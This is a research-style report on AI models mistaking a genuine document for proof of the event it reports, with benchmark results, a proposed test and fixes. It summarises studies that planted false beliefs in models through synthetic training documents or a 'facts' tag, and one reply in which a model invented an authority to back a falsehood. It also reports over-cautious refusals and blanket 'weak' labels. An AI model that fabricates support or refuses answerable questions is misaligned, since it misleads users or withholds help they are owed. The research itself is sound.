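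A high score on these claims says little about whether a model knows when to stop. In AVeriTeC's development set of 500 claims, 61% are refuted and only 7% have the label "not enough evidence". If only the verdicts counted, a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%, and a model that never admitted to a lack of evidence could still score 93%. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists a verdict accuracy of 75.2% for the best system it compares, and 53.2% for GPT-4o without any evidence, which is worse than always answering "refuted". (AVeriTeC's own scoring is stricter and gives credit for a verdict only if the system also found suitable evidence.)

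The annotation rules often tell people to suppose that the evidence is true. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) studied whether the sources that Wikipedia cites support its articles about notable people. Under their rule, a set of sentences, S, supports a claim if, "supposing the contents of S were true", a reader would have more reason to accept the claim. The rule suits an audit of citations, and with it they found that the cited sources they could read did not support about 27% of the claims in the articles' main text.

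The same rule lets part of the authenticity-as-proof error go undetected. If the port authority writes that the contractor skipped the inspection, that sentence counts as full support for the claim that the contractor skipped it, however the authority found out, so a model that takes the authority's word gets full marks. These benchmarks can catch a model that goes beyond the text in its claims about cause and fault, but they cannot show that the document's genuineness led it to do so, because no item changes whether the document is genuine. ForceBench and LaunderBench have the same limit, although they test overstated claims and copied sources much more closely.

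### Hearsay questions

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, includes one that comes closer to testing for this error, because the model has to work out what somebody is using a statement to prove. The task has 94 test questions on the US definition of hearsay. For each, the model must decide whether there was a statement, whether someone made it outside court, and whether a party is offering it to prove what it asserts.

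| Type of evidence | Questions | Hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement made while testifying in court | 14 | No |
| Conduct that does not communicate a message | 19 | No |
| A spoken statement offered to prove what it asserts | 29 | Yes |
| A written statement or gesture offered to prove what it asserts | 12 | Yes |
| A statement offered for some other purpose | 20 | No |

The last group matters most here because, to answer correctly, a model has to distinguish whether a statement was made from whether it is true. Suppose the question is whether Alex is a soccer fan, and a witness heard Alex call Real Madrid the greatest soccer team in the world. The remark is not hearsay, because it suggests that Alex is a fan whether or not Real Madrid is the greatest team.

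*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 64 of these questions, first with no guidance and then with written rules on hearsay. The researchers then revised the rules twice.

| Model | No rules | First rules | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 92.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
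| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 76.6% | 81.2% | 90.6% |

Without any rules, the models answered about four in five questions correctly, much better than the 61% they would have scored by always answering "no". Their successors may do better. The final column probably overstates performance, because Zha and colleagues used some of Opus's mistakes on the 64 test questions when they revised the rules.

The first revision shows why a tester should not rely on an overall score. The models had too often treated statements about a speaker's knowledge or state of mind as offered for a purpose other than proving their truth, so the researchers told them that such statements are still hearsay. The average score rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.9%, but the models began to label too many statements as hearsay. On the 14 questions about statements that were offered for another purpose, Opus fell from 13 right answers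 to 7, Haiku from 13 to 8 and Kimi from 11 to 4. The second revision raised these scores to 14, 14 and 12.

A perfect score on LegalBench's hearsay questions would not show that a model can judge what a document proves. In one question, a wife offers a death certificate to prove that her husband is dead, and the right answer is that the certificate is hearsay. A death certificate is usually excellent evidence of death, and US courts have exceptions to the hearsay rule that admit such records. Guha and colleagues left out these exceptions and did not ask whether the husband had died.

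### Real sources that do not support the claim

The Claim-Law Authority Warrant framework deals directly with a genuine source that a model uses for the wrong claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, apply it to each statement in a legal answer that could change what the user does. A source warrants such a statement if it meets five conditions:

- The source exists.
- It supports the statement.
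- It applies to the user's situation.
- It was current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the model gives it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit in ordinary cases, but a neighbouring rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. They summarise the problem as "Authentic + topical ≠ warranted": the citation is real and on the right subject, but it does not support the answer.

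One proposed scheme has seven labels for the relation between a source and a statement: direct support, support by inference, partial support, contradiction, silence on the point, out of scope and unsettled. A tester could use most of them for factual reports as well. If a port authority's report describes a missed inspection but not who had to carry it out, the tester would label it "partial support" for the claim that the contractor is at fault and "silence on the point" for the claim that the inspection was the contractor's duty.

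The framework has a separate grade for how the model responds. Depending on the evidence, the model should answer, narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false assumption or abstain. A model that refused to discuss the appeal deadline would avoid a false statement but still fail, because the 60-day rule was available.

For the pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each by hand, without using an AI model. One answer applied a default rule, one refused, and one stated only what the sources supported. All 18 answers passed the checks for a real source and a relevant topic. Five of the six default answers failed on warrant, all six refusals failed on the response, and all six careful answers passed. Because the researchers designed the answers to differ in this way, the pilot shows that the labels can separate them, but not how often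 any model makes these mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal would matter less if the new labels rarely changed how real systems compare.

Their paired cases are especially useful for testing for the authenticity-as-proof error. They match the veterans' case with a nearly identical one against a private company, in which "30 days" is the right answer. A model that always answered "30 days" would get the veterans' case wrong, and one that always refused would fail both.

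### A test that changes only the note

A tester can use the same approach for genuineness by keeping a document fixed and changing a short note above it. The document is an accident report from an invented port authority about an invented contractor. The model sees it without a note, with a note that the authority's records office has confirmed issuing it, or with a note that the office has shown it to be a forgery.

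For each form, the tester asks about five claims in separate conversations, so the model cannot compare its answers. One claim, about wording, is that the report contains a particular sentence, which any reader can check. The other four go beyond the text, and each needs a control document with the same issuer, length and layout but much better evidence.

| Claim | What the test report contains | What the matched control contains |
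|---|---|---|
| Event: the contractor skipped the inspection | The authority's statement that it did, without a basis | The contractor's log, gate records and crew interviews, which all point to a missed inspection |
| Cause: the missed inspection caused the collapse | A paragraph on the missed inspection, then one on the collapse | Laboratory tests of the failed part, the inspection checklist that covers it, and tests that rule out other causes |
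| Fault: the contractor is at fault | The authority's statement that the contractor is to blame | The contract that required the inspection, the contractor's admission that it had no excuse, and a court's final judgment against it |
| Operation: the crane was lifting a load | The authority's statement that the crane was "in service" | Data from the controls and two witnesses' accounts of the lift |

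The model can answer "established", "contradicted" or "not established". The instructions should define these terms by how likely it is that the event happened, for example at least 80% for "established", at most 20% for "contradicted", and anything in between for "not established". The model should also give its probability as a number.

The prompt also has to supply some background to make the right probability calculable. For the fault claim, it could use the invented figures from the earlier calculation: a 30% starting chance of fault, the authority's error rates, and a 90% share of genuine documents. These numbers make the test partly an arithmetic problem. A second version without them would be closer to ordinary use but would have no exact right answer.

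With no note or with the certificate, the model should call the wording and the controls "established" and the four claims in the test report "not established". If the note reveals a forgery, the wording is still "established" because the sentence is still on the page, but all other claims should be "not established", including those in the controls. "Contradicted" would be wrong, since a forger may have written something true. A model that gives the same answers after learning of the forgery is probably ignoring the notes, so giving the same answers with the certificate would not be evidence of good judgment.

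Two more checks are easy to add. The tester can ask the model whether the port authority issued the report, because the certificate should make the model more confident of that. The tester can also add an irrelevant note of the same length, such as one giving the number of pages, to see whether any extra line at the top changes the answers.

People should agree on the right answers before a model is tested. As in AVeriTeC, a second reviewer can judge each item from the evidence alone, and the tester can drop items the reviewers disagree on. This step takes most of the effort. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 legal prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

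### A worked result

Suppose a tester writes 200 test reports and 200 matched controls, and decides in advance that the main comparison will be between the fault claim with the certificate and the same claim without it. The figures below are invented.

| | Accepted with certificate | Not accepted with certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a note | 58 | 4 | 62 |
| Not accepted without a note | 60 | 78 | 138 |
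| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

Without a note, the model accepts the fault claim for 62 of the 200 reports (31%). With the certificate, it accepts the claim for 118 (59%), an increase of 28 percentage points. It also accepts 190 of the 200 certified controls (95%), so its acceptance rate is 36 points higher for claims that the document settles than for claims that it does not.

A model with perfect judgment would have a gap of 100 points and no rise. The tester needs both figures because a model that accepted everything or rejected everything would also show no rise, but its gap would be zero. In this example, the model can still tell strong evidence from weak. If it also accepted 190 controls without a note, its gap without one would be 64 points, so the certificate would have removed almost half of that gap.

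Each report appears both with and without the certificate, so the right statistical test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the reports on which the model changed its answer:

1. The model changed its answer on 60 + 4 = 64 reports.
2. If the certificate had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and about 32 would go each way.
3. The test statistic is (60 − 4)² / 64, which is 49. A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level.
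4. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 4 is about 7 in 100 trillion.

The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 21 to 35 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This calculation treats the 200 reports as independent. If the tester had made them from ten templates by changing the names, the interval would be much too narrow.

A test with far fewer than 64 questions could miss a large effect. Zha and colleagues used 64 hearsay questions, and Kimi's improvement from 49 correct answers to 58 was only just significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.049).

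### How much of the rise the certificate could justify

Proof that a report is genuine should sometimes change a reader's mind, so a significant rise in acceptances is not necessarily a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the background figures in the prompt give a probability of fault of about 45% without a note and 46% with the certificate, both far below the 80% needed for "established". Therefore, none of the 60 changes to acceptance was justified, and all 118 acceptances with the certificate were wrong.

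The 62 acceptances without a note were also errors. The model may have taken the finding as fact because it came from an authority, or it may have overlooked the background figures. Because the report looked official in both versions, the 28-point rise measures only the effect of adding the certificate. To measure the effect of official status, the tester would have to attribute the same report to a private author with the same stated error rates.

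The share of claims a model accepts also doesn't measure how likely it rates each one. If the model rated fault 79% likely in many of the reports, the certificate could push those ratings past the 80% mark with a tiny, reasonable increase. The model's stated probabilities can show whether this happened. If they rose by two points on average, the certificate had about the right effect, and the problem is that the model's starting probabilities were far too high. If they rose from 45% to 65%, the certificate had more than ten times its proper effect.

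With different background figures, a 28-point rise would be too small. In the earlier example of a very accurate authority whose reports are often forged, the right probability rises from 53% without a note to 89% with the certificate. A good model would accept none of the 200 claims without a note and all of them with the certificate. Running both versions is better than running either alone, because a model that has merely learned to disregard certificates would pass the first version and fail this one.

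### Ways the test can mislead

Memorized facts can make a model look more careful or more careless than it is. If the report described the 2008 Manhattan collapse, a model might reject a false account of the cause because it remembered the federal investigation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to prevent this by ordering their claims by date, so that a model trained on earlier text could not have seen the answers. Their newest claims are from December 2021, so this no longer works for current models. Invented names solve most of the problem, but a model may still assume that contractors who skip inspections are usually to blame. Asking the same questions without the report shows how much the model relies on such assumptions. The invented details must also look ordinary, because in LaunderBench some placeholder web addresses led a cautious model to reject sound evidence.

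A second model that marks the answers may make the same error as the model under test. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges may accept a source that is on the right topic but does not support the claim, and they want experts to confirm the judgments that matter most. The judge's errors could completely hide the certificate's effect. Suppose the judge catches all 62 wrong acceptances made without the certificate, but misses half of the 118 made with it because the certificate misleads the judge too. It would then report 62 errors without the certificate and 59 with it.

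A judge can agree well with human annotators and still make this error. Walden and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label nearly all of their claims after it agreed with people on a pilot set of 160 about as well as people agreed with one another. But the people and the model were all following a rule to assume the evidence was true. Fixed answer options make a judge unnecessary. If the tester wants free-text answers, the judge should see the answer key but not the certificate, and people should check a sample from each version.

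Leading questions can also change the answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) rephrased questions about law, finance and medicine while keeping the facts the same, and included all 94 of LegalBench's hearsay cases. Nine open models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" They answered 52% to 61% of the individual questions correctly, but no model answered every version of any case correctly. That standard is very strict. Each case had about 63 versions on average, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 4% of cases. Still, the models were generally more accurate when the right answer was "yes", which suggests a tendency to agree. These models had at most 70 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

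Stronger models are also susceptible. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, includes pairs of items that differ only in whether the instructions push the model towards a particular view. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of 13 models on these pairs, 0.83 out of 1, but it scored 0.93 on items testing whether it would accept invented facts or citations. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

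In the crane test, a question such as "Does this certified report prove that the contractor was at fault?" would encourage the model to answer yes. The tester should use the same neutral wording for every version and vary the order of the answer options. A constant tendency to agree would then inflate both the 31% and the 59%, but would partly cancel out in the difference between them.

A model forced to answer yes or no has to guess when it thinks the evidence is inconclusive. In the experiments on copied news, adding an "unsure" option showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent disbelief was mostly uncertainty. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) let models answer "unknown". Seven models did so for 3% to 5% of claims about settled general knowledge, but for 15% to 36% of claims about reported events. The benchmark labels every claim true or false, so "unknown" never counts as correct,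 and these rates cannot separate sensible caution from excessive caution. The crane test can, because "not established" is right for the weak reports and wrong for their matched controls.

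## Corrections that do not retrain the model

A developer whose model treats a certificate as proof of an event can try to correct the mistake without retraining the model. The easiest method is to reword a prompt, and the most invasive is to alter the model's internal activity while it answers. Researchers have measured these methods on related mistakes, such as overstated claims and copied sources, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the methods would work on this one.

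### Asking how strong a claim the passage supports

ForceBench tested whether four models preferred a claim that a passage supported to an overstated one. With a generic prompt that asked only whether the passage supported a claim, the models failed to prefer the supported claim in 47.2% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the five ways a claim can go too far and instructed the models to work out the strongest claim the passage warranted, then decide whether the given claim went further. With this prompt, the failure rate fell to 24.5%.

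Two other prompts show why the failure rate fell. One left out the list and asked whether the passage supported the claim exactly as worded. The failure rate was again 24.5%, so the models did not need the list. The other told the models to focus on source authority, clarity, citation placement, completeness and fluency, which the researchers had chosen because they were irrelevant. The failure rate was 50.9%. This prompt used the same answer labels and asked for the same written explanation as the successful ones, so the improvement came from the question about strength. Checking the source's authority, which might well come first on a checklist for official documents, would not address this problem.

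Nearly all the remaining failures were ties, in which a model accepted both claims or rejected both. The failure rate therefore counts excessive caution as well as credulity. A simple program that looked for lost qualifiers, such as "may" becoming "will", did about as well as the better prompts, with a failure rate of 23.2%. It needs almost no computing power, but Wang and colleagues had designed it around the same five kinds of overstatement, and it still failed on 43.6% of the pairs about dates.

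If a system already checks its answers, rewording the prompt is nearly free. Otherwise, it needs an extra model call to check the claims.

Suppose the crane report says that the contractor skipped the inspection, gives no basis for this, and then describes the collapse. A user asks what happened, and a model answers:

> The port authority's official report confirms that a missed inspection caused the collapse and that the contractor is at fault.

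A second prompt could ask, "What is the strongest claim this report supports, and does the answer go further?" The model should then correct the answer to something like this:

> The contractor skipped an inspection before the crane collapsed. The report does not say what caused the collapse or who was at fault.

This removes the unsupported claims about cause and fault, but the first sentence still relies on the authority's word that the inspection was missed. ForceBench's prompts would not catch this, because they check only what the passage supports, and the passage includes the claim that the contractor skipped the inspection. The model also needs to check how the authority knew.

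### Recording separate judgments

One way to make the model ask is to have it fill in a short record before it answers:

| Field | Entry for the claim that the contractor skipped the inspection |
|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | Yes, the authority's register lists it |
| What does it say? | "The contractor skipped the inspection" |
| How could the author know? | The report does not explain |
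| What is established? | The authority made this statement; whether the contractor skipped the inspection is not established |

The answer should follow the last field:

> The port authority's report says that the contractor skipped an inspection before the collapse, but not how the authority reached that conclusion. The report does not identify a cause or assign fault. The contractor's log and the port's gate records could help show whether the inspection took place.

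If the report instead described a log, gate records and crew interviews that all indicated a missed inspection, the third field would list this evidence and the fourth would read "the contractor skipped the inspection." The model should then state this plainly, without a general warning about official reports. Cause and fault would each need a separate record.

### Passing the verdict on unchanged

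A model can make the right judgment but fail to carry it into the final answer. Jiao and colleagues tested this in LaunderBench with a two-step system. In the first step, a model wrote a short summary of several web pages that repeated the same claim. In the second, a model answered the user's question from the summary alone.

The table shows how many of 100 claims with a weak origin each model presented as established in the second step.

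| Answering model | Weak origins it labelled correctly when asked | Established, from its own summary | Established, with its own label added | Established, with Claude Opus 4.8's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries did not reflect its correct judgments. Adding GPT-4o's own label almost solved the problem. With Opus's label, the four models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported controls.

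The label was part of a record that gave the claimed value, the type of source, whether anyone had verified the value, and the basis for the judgment. The source types were independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting, and unknown. The results were the same when a program turned the record into a fixed English sentence. When Opus instead wrote its own prose warning, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added caveats that went beyond its verdict.

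These perfect scores depend on a correct verdict. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the records, it wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak origins as independent sources. The answering models then presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on a wrong label and in none of the 236 based on a correct one. If a model marks the skipped inspection as established because the crane report has a seal, later steps will probably repeat the mistake.

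A developer should test the model that fills in the record on both weak and strong evidence. Nine of the 20 models that Jiao and colleagues tested labelled every case correctly. Mistral-7B also caught all 100 weak origins, but it recognized only one of the 96 controls with strong evidence because it called almost everything weak.

Giving the answering model more information about the sources is less reliable than giving it a verdict. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini was given the pages and a full list of which page cited which, but still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established. When it was also given the type of source, it presented none of them as established.

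The cost depends on how often a system reuses the record. Opus cost $12.80 per 1,000 questions when it answered directly. Writing 1,000 records with Opus cost $11.30, and a cheaper model could then answer from them for about $0.09 per 1,000 questions. When GPT-5-mini wrote the records, the whole process cost about $1.50 per 1,000 questions. But GPT-5-mini made none of these mistakes when it answered directly, so a record is most useful when several answers depend on the same judgment or when somebody needs to audit it.

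The original labels had no option for a single reliable source that other pages copy, such as a careful crane report reprinted by ten news sites. Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to the version they released. They tested only one claim per record, and their labels marked whether sources were independent, so the four-field crane record goes beyond what they tested.

### Rules enforced by code

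A program can also refuse to accept certain inferences, whatever the model concludes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested such a system on 300 claims from AVeriTeC. Each claim came with the evidence that human annotators had recorded, mixed with passages about other claims. The system worked in five steps:

1. Two model calls proposed findings for or against the claim, with exact quotations.
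2. A program discarded any quotation that did not appear in the passage it cited.
3. An auditor model judged what each quotation established, without knowing which side the proposer had taken. Its instructions warned that "Genuine citations do not by themselves establish anything."
4. The program admitted a finding only if the auditor agreed with the proposer, the quotations covered the whole claim, and the inference was direct or numerical.
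5. The program worked out a verdict from the admitted findings, or abstained if there were none.

The rules do not let missing evidence count as disproof, so they should stop a model from reading "we found no record of an inspection" as "no inspection took place". But they would also block that inference when a well-kept log justifies it.

The researchers tried six combinations of models. Across these combinations, 77% to 81% of the system's definite verdicts were correct, but it abstained on 44% to 49% of the claims. With one small model in every role, the system reached 166 definite verdicts, of which 78% were correct. The same model working alone reached 203, of which 75% were correct. The system was only slightly more accurate than the single model when it reached a verdict, and it used more than four times as much text per claim.

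The method worked better as a second opinion. Using its verdict where it reached one, and the single model's answer otherwise, raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 195 out of 300. Taking the majority of five answers from the single model gave 196 at a similar cost, but did not produce a list of quotations for a person to check.

These results are for the whole system. The inference rules alone blocked 6% to 15% of the proposed findings, and some of those findings were right. For example, one claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But one rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. This claim gave no year, so the system abstained with all six combinations of models.

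The rules also let some bad findings through. In a separate test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The system with the small model still reached verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims. For example, it rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, based on a real quotation from a passage about an unrelated story that mentioned a prank website called React 365.

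The crane report states directly that "the contractor skipped the inspection", so these rules could admit the claim whatever the authority based it on. A developer could add a rule that an event counts as established only if the record includes a basis for it, such as logs that the authority's engineers examined. Code can check that the basis field is filled in, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the basis is good enough.

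### Changing the model's internal activity

The most invasive method requires access to the model's internals, so users of closed commercial models cannot apply it. Kumar and Chopra tested whether removing the internal pattern for a source's endorsement could work as a correction. The table shows how often five open models followed an incorrect source on trivia and on questions about everyday physical tasks.

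| Model | Trivia, before → after | Physical tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 43% → 5% | 57% → 5% |
| GPT-OSS | 60% → 44% | 88% → 73% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83% → 64% | 96% → 78% |
| OLMo-2 | 83% → 53% | 89% → 67% |
| Gemma-4 | 59% → 56% | 98% → 97% |

The method nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3.5, helped three other models and failed in Gemma-4. The pattern came from trivia questions, so the results on physical tasks show that it carried over to another subject.

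Kumar and Chopra also checked whether the intervention damaged other abilities. They gave each model 300 difficult questions on many subjects and 200 school mathematics problems, and found no significant change in accuracy. The samples were small, so the results do not rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

They did not test whether the models still benefited from correct sources. This is a serious gap, because a model could resist false endorsements by ignoring all endorsements, including true ones that would have helped it.

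Mammen and colleagues found a similar pattern by a different method, comparing a model's activity on correct answers written in an expert's style and in a novice's style, with no job titles. Subtracting the difference moved several models' accuracy back towards its normal level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. They report no checks on other abilities, and no results for this intervention when the physician was right. Correct endorsements had greatly improved DeepSeek-R1's answers, so if the intervention removes that benefit, it could lower accuracy overall.

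Until researchers run that test, changing a model's activity is a poor default when the model reads official documents. It could make the model less likely to accept a valid letter of appointment, as well as an unsupported finding of fault.

### What signatures, content credentials and watermarks can do

Technology that proves where a file came from does not correct the error of treating a genuine document as proof of the event it describes. A digital signature cannot show that the signed statement is true, and neither can content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and editing history. A watermark is a detectable pattern in text, an image or a recording, and developers often use one to mark AI-generated material.

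A watermark might show that an AI system wrote a summary of the crane report, but the summary could still be accurate. *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes a system that records a claim's origin and later changes separately from the evidence for it. The system does not treat the origin as proof that the claim is supported.

These tools still help against forgery, especially when forgeries are common and the issuer is rarely wrong, but a signature cannot show how often the issuer is wrong.

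In the four-field record, the software that checks a signature should enter the result only in the field on genuineness. The label shown to users and models should also be specific. "Signed by the port authority" describes what the software checked, while "verified" could suggest that somebody had checked the inspection too.

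## How the error could be trained out

Prompts and checking programs don't change the model itself, so each developer has to add them separately. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and could in principle correct the error wherever people use the model. The experiments below trained models on related problems, such as favouring certain sources, giving extra weight to repeated text and overstating confidence. None trained a model to stop treating a genuine document as proof of the event it describes, so the training recipe in this section is an inference from their results.

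### How training may create the error

A language model first learns by predicting the next words in a large amount of text. Official statements in that text usually match the facts. After a port authority reports that a contractor skipped an inspection, later news stories and court papers will mostly treat the inspection as skipped, and a model that also treats it as skipped will predict them well. Working out how the authority knew would do little to improve those predictions.

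Models can learn a source's record in this way. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a small open model, Pythia 2.8B. The researchers trained it on statements that a made-up alias stood for a famous person, each labelled with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always matched the questions and answers about that alias elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other string never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each string, but without any questions about the new aliases. When tested, the model made more use of the new statements that carried the reliable string.

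The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it grew when the string was a more reliable indicator of truth. But when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on statements with a third string it had never seen before, which doesn't fit the other results.

An impressive name on a training document may have little effect on whether a model believes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and well known, invented, or missing, and this made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Repeating the claim clearly and consistently across the documents mattered much more. These results concern what a model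 absorbs during training, so they are only indirect evidence about how it reads a report in its prompt.

There is better evidence that the next stage of training can create a bias towards a source. At this stage, developers often show the model pairs of responses and train it to prefer the better one. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way, using 5,000 pairs about shopping. In each pair, the better response chose the product that met more of the customer's requirements. The researchers labelled the products with invented shops and varied how often one shop had the better product. They then tested the models on products that met the requirements equally well.

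| How often the shop had the better product in training | How often the models later chose it between equal products |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |

The models learned this bias as a shortcut from correct grades, not from a grader who liked the shop. The preferred response was always the one with the better product. Models could learn a similar shortcut of trusting official reports if most of the reports in their training examples happened to be well supported. The same researchers found that such preferences can be strong in practice. They looked at how 12 models searching the web for products, hotels and papers chose between two items when one met one fewer requirement than the other. The typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but 2% of the time when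 the sites were reversed.

Graders who reward visible citations might teach the error more directly. In the test on clinical guidelines, a grader who checked only that the quotations were real would have given Claude Opus 5 nearly full marks, although most of its claims went beyond what its quotations supported. We can only guess how much this happens in commercial training.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also deliberately trained a similar error into Qwen3-8B. They wanted a model for safety tests that would believe any statement inside a "facts" tag, so they trained it on tagged false statements, each followed by a document that treated the statement as true. On new false statements, the share of answers that relied on the statement without mentioning the tag rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 statements and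 86% after 10,000. In one reply, the model invented an authority to support the false statement and dismissed the true account as outdated. Training could plausibly teach a model to trust an official seal in the same way.

### Building the training examples

A trainer can make the shortcut stop working by using contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical examples that have different right answers because the evidence differs. For the crane report, each set would start with one document and questions about every step, from whether the authority issued it to whether the contractor was at fault. Other versions of the document would add evidence that settles some of the claims.

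| What the file contains | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| A report that says the contractor skipped the inspection, with no basis, and an entry for the report in the authority's register | Did the authority issue this report? | Yes. |
| The same | Did the contractor skip the inspection? | The authority says so but does not explain how it knew. The contractor's log or the port's gate records could help settle it. |
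| The same report with the log, gate records and crew interviews, all pointing to a missed inspection | Did the contractor skip the inspection? | Yes. The log has no entry, nobody came through the gate, and the crew saw no inspector. |
| The same | Did the missed inspection cause the collapse? | The file does not show this. Tests of the part that failed would be the place to start. |
| A valid contract that requires monthly inspections | Did the contractor have a duty to inspect the crane? | Yes, every month. |

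The training set needs plain "yes" answers as much as doubtful ones. If every official document in it came with a warning, the model could learn to treat a seal as a sign that the event was not established. Sutradhar and Roger faced the same problem in reverse. They mixed in true statements so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions to keep its other behavior unchanged.

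Naming the missing evidence is worthwhile because a model may otherwise fill the gap with an assumption about the source. Song and colleagues found that when a customer specified a price and the product listings gave none, models justified picking a favoured shop by reasoning that it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced this preference in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. A general instruction that the shop had nothing to do with the price changed the preference by no more than 1.3 points. Similarly, a warning that official status isn't proof may do less than pointing to the gate records. But the experiment supplied the missing fact instead of only naming it, so a trainer would have to check that the target answers have the intended effect.

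Balancing the training examples can also undo an existing bias. Before training, the three models in Song and colleagues' study chose Amazon over a rival shop in 54–63% of choices between equal products. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it in 50–52%.

A trainer should not copy this balance exactly for official documents. Amazon's name is irrelevant if both products visibly meet the requirements, but a port authority's record matters when a reader can't see the evidence behind its finding. The seal should therefore be uninformative only among files with the same evidence and equally accurate issuers. In other files, the trainer should include how often the authority is wrong and how common forgeries are, so that the weight a certificate deserves ranges from slight to large.

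The variety of documents probably matters more than their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts generated them. More variety made little difference when the models were asked about a claim directly, but it made them much better at applying the claim to related questions. A model might therefore learn less from a thousand copies of the crane report with new names than from a smaller set with laboratory certificates, minutes, permits and complaints.

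A model might learn the contents of the invented reports as facts. Labelling them as false would not reliably prevent this. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model could easily recognize such documents as false. Yet training on them still implanted plausible claims about as well as it did without the warning, which weakened the effect only for egregious claims, such as a false law of gravity. It is safer to invent all the names and to train the model only on the words of the answer. In a version of the experiment that used conversations, the model adopted the false claims less when the user's words were left out of the training.

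### Rewarding the right probability

The model should also state how likely each claim is, and the trainer needs a way to score that number. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best average score to a model that states the true probability. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a penalty:

penalty = (*q* − *y*)²

Here *q* is the probability that the model states, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is true in a share *p* of such cases, the average penalty is:

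(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), so it does best by making *q* equal to *p*.

With invented cases, the trainer can decide what happened before writing the report. A program could generate cases from the figures in the earlier calculation, so that 46% of the reports that blame the contractor are right. Suppose the matched controls add much stronger evidence, so that the contractor is at fault in 97% of those cases. The table shows the average penalty for four ways of answering.

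| What the model states | Weak reports | Matched controls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% for weak reports, 97% for controls | 0.248 | 0.029 | 0.139 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 95% | 0.489 | 0.030 | 0.259 |
| Always 10% | 0.378 | 0.786 | 0.582 |

Most of the training signal comes from the controls. On the weak reports alone, a model that always answers 50% loses only 0.002 more than a perfect one, so even a proper scoring rule would barely discourage that answer. Once the trainer includes the controls, the model's average penalty is nearly twice that of a perfect one.

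Rewarding only caution would be worse, because it would push the model towards refusal. Suppose the trainer deducts a point whenever the model accepts an unsupported claim, and does nothing else. A careful model that wrongly accepts 5 of 100 weak reports would lose five points, while a model that answers "not established" to everything would lose none, even though it would also reject every control.

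A trainer who supplies the claim and knows whether it is true can apply the penalty directly, without reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this method reaches the same optimum without the random noise of sampling answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to models that write their confidence as a number, and proves that the score is best when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

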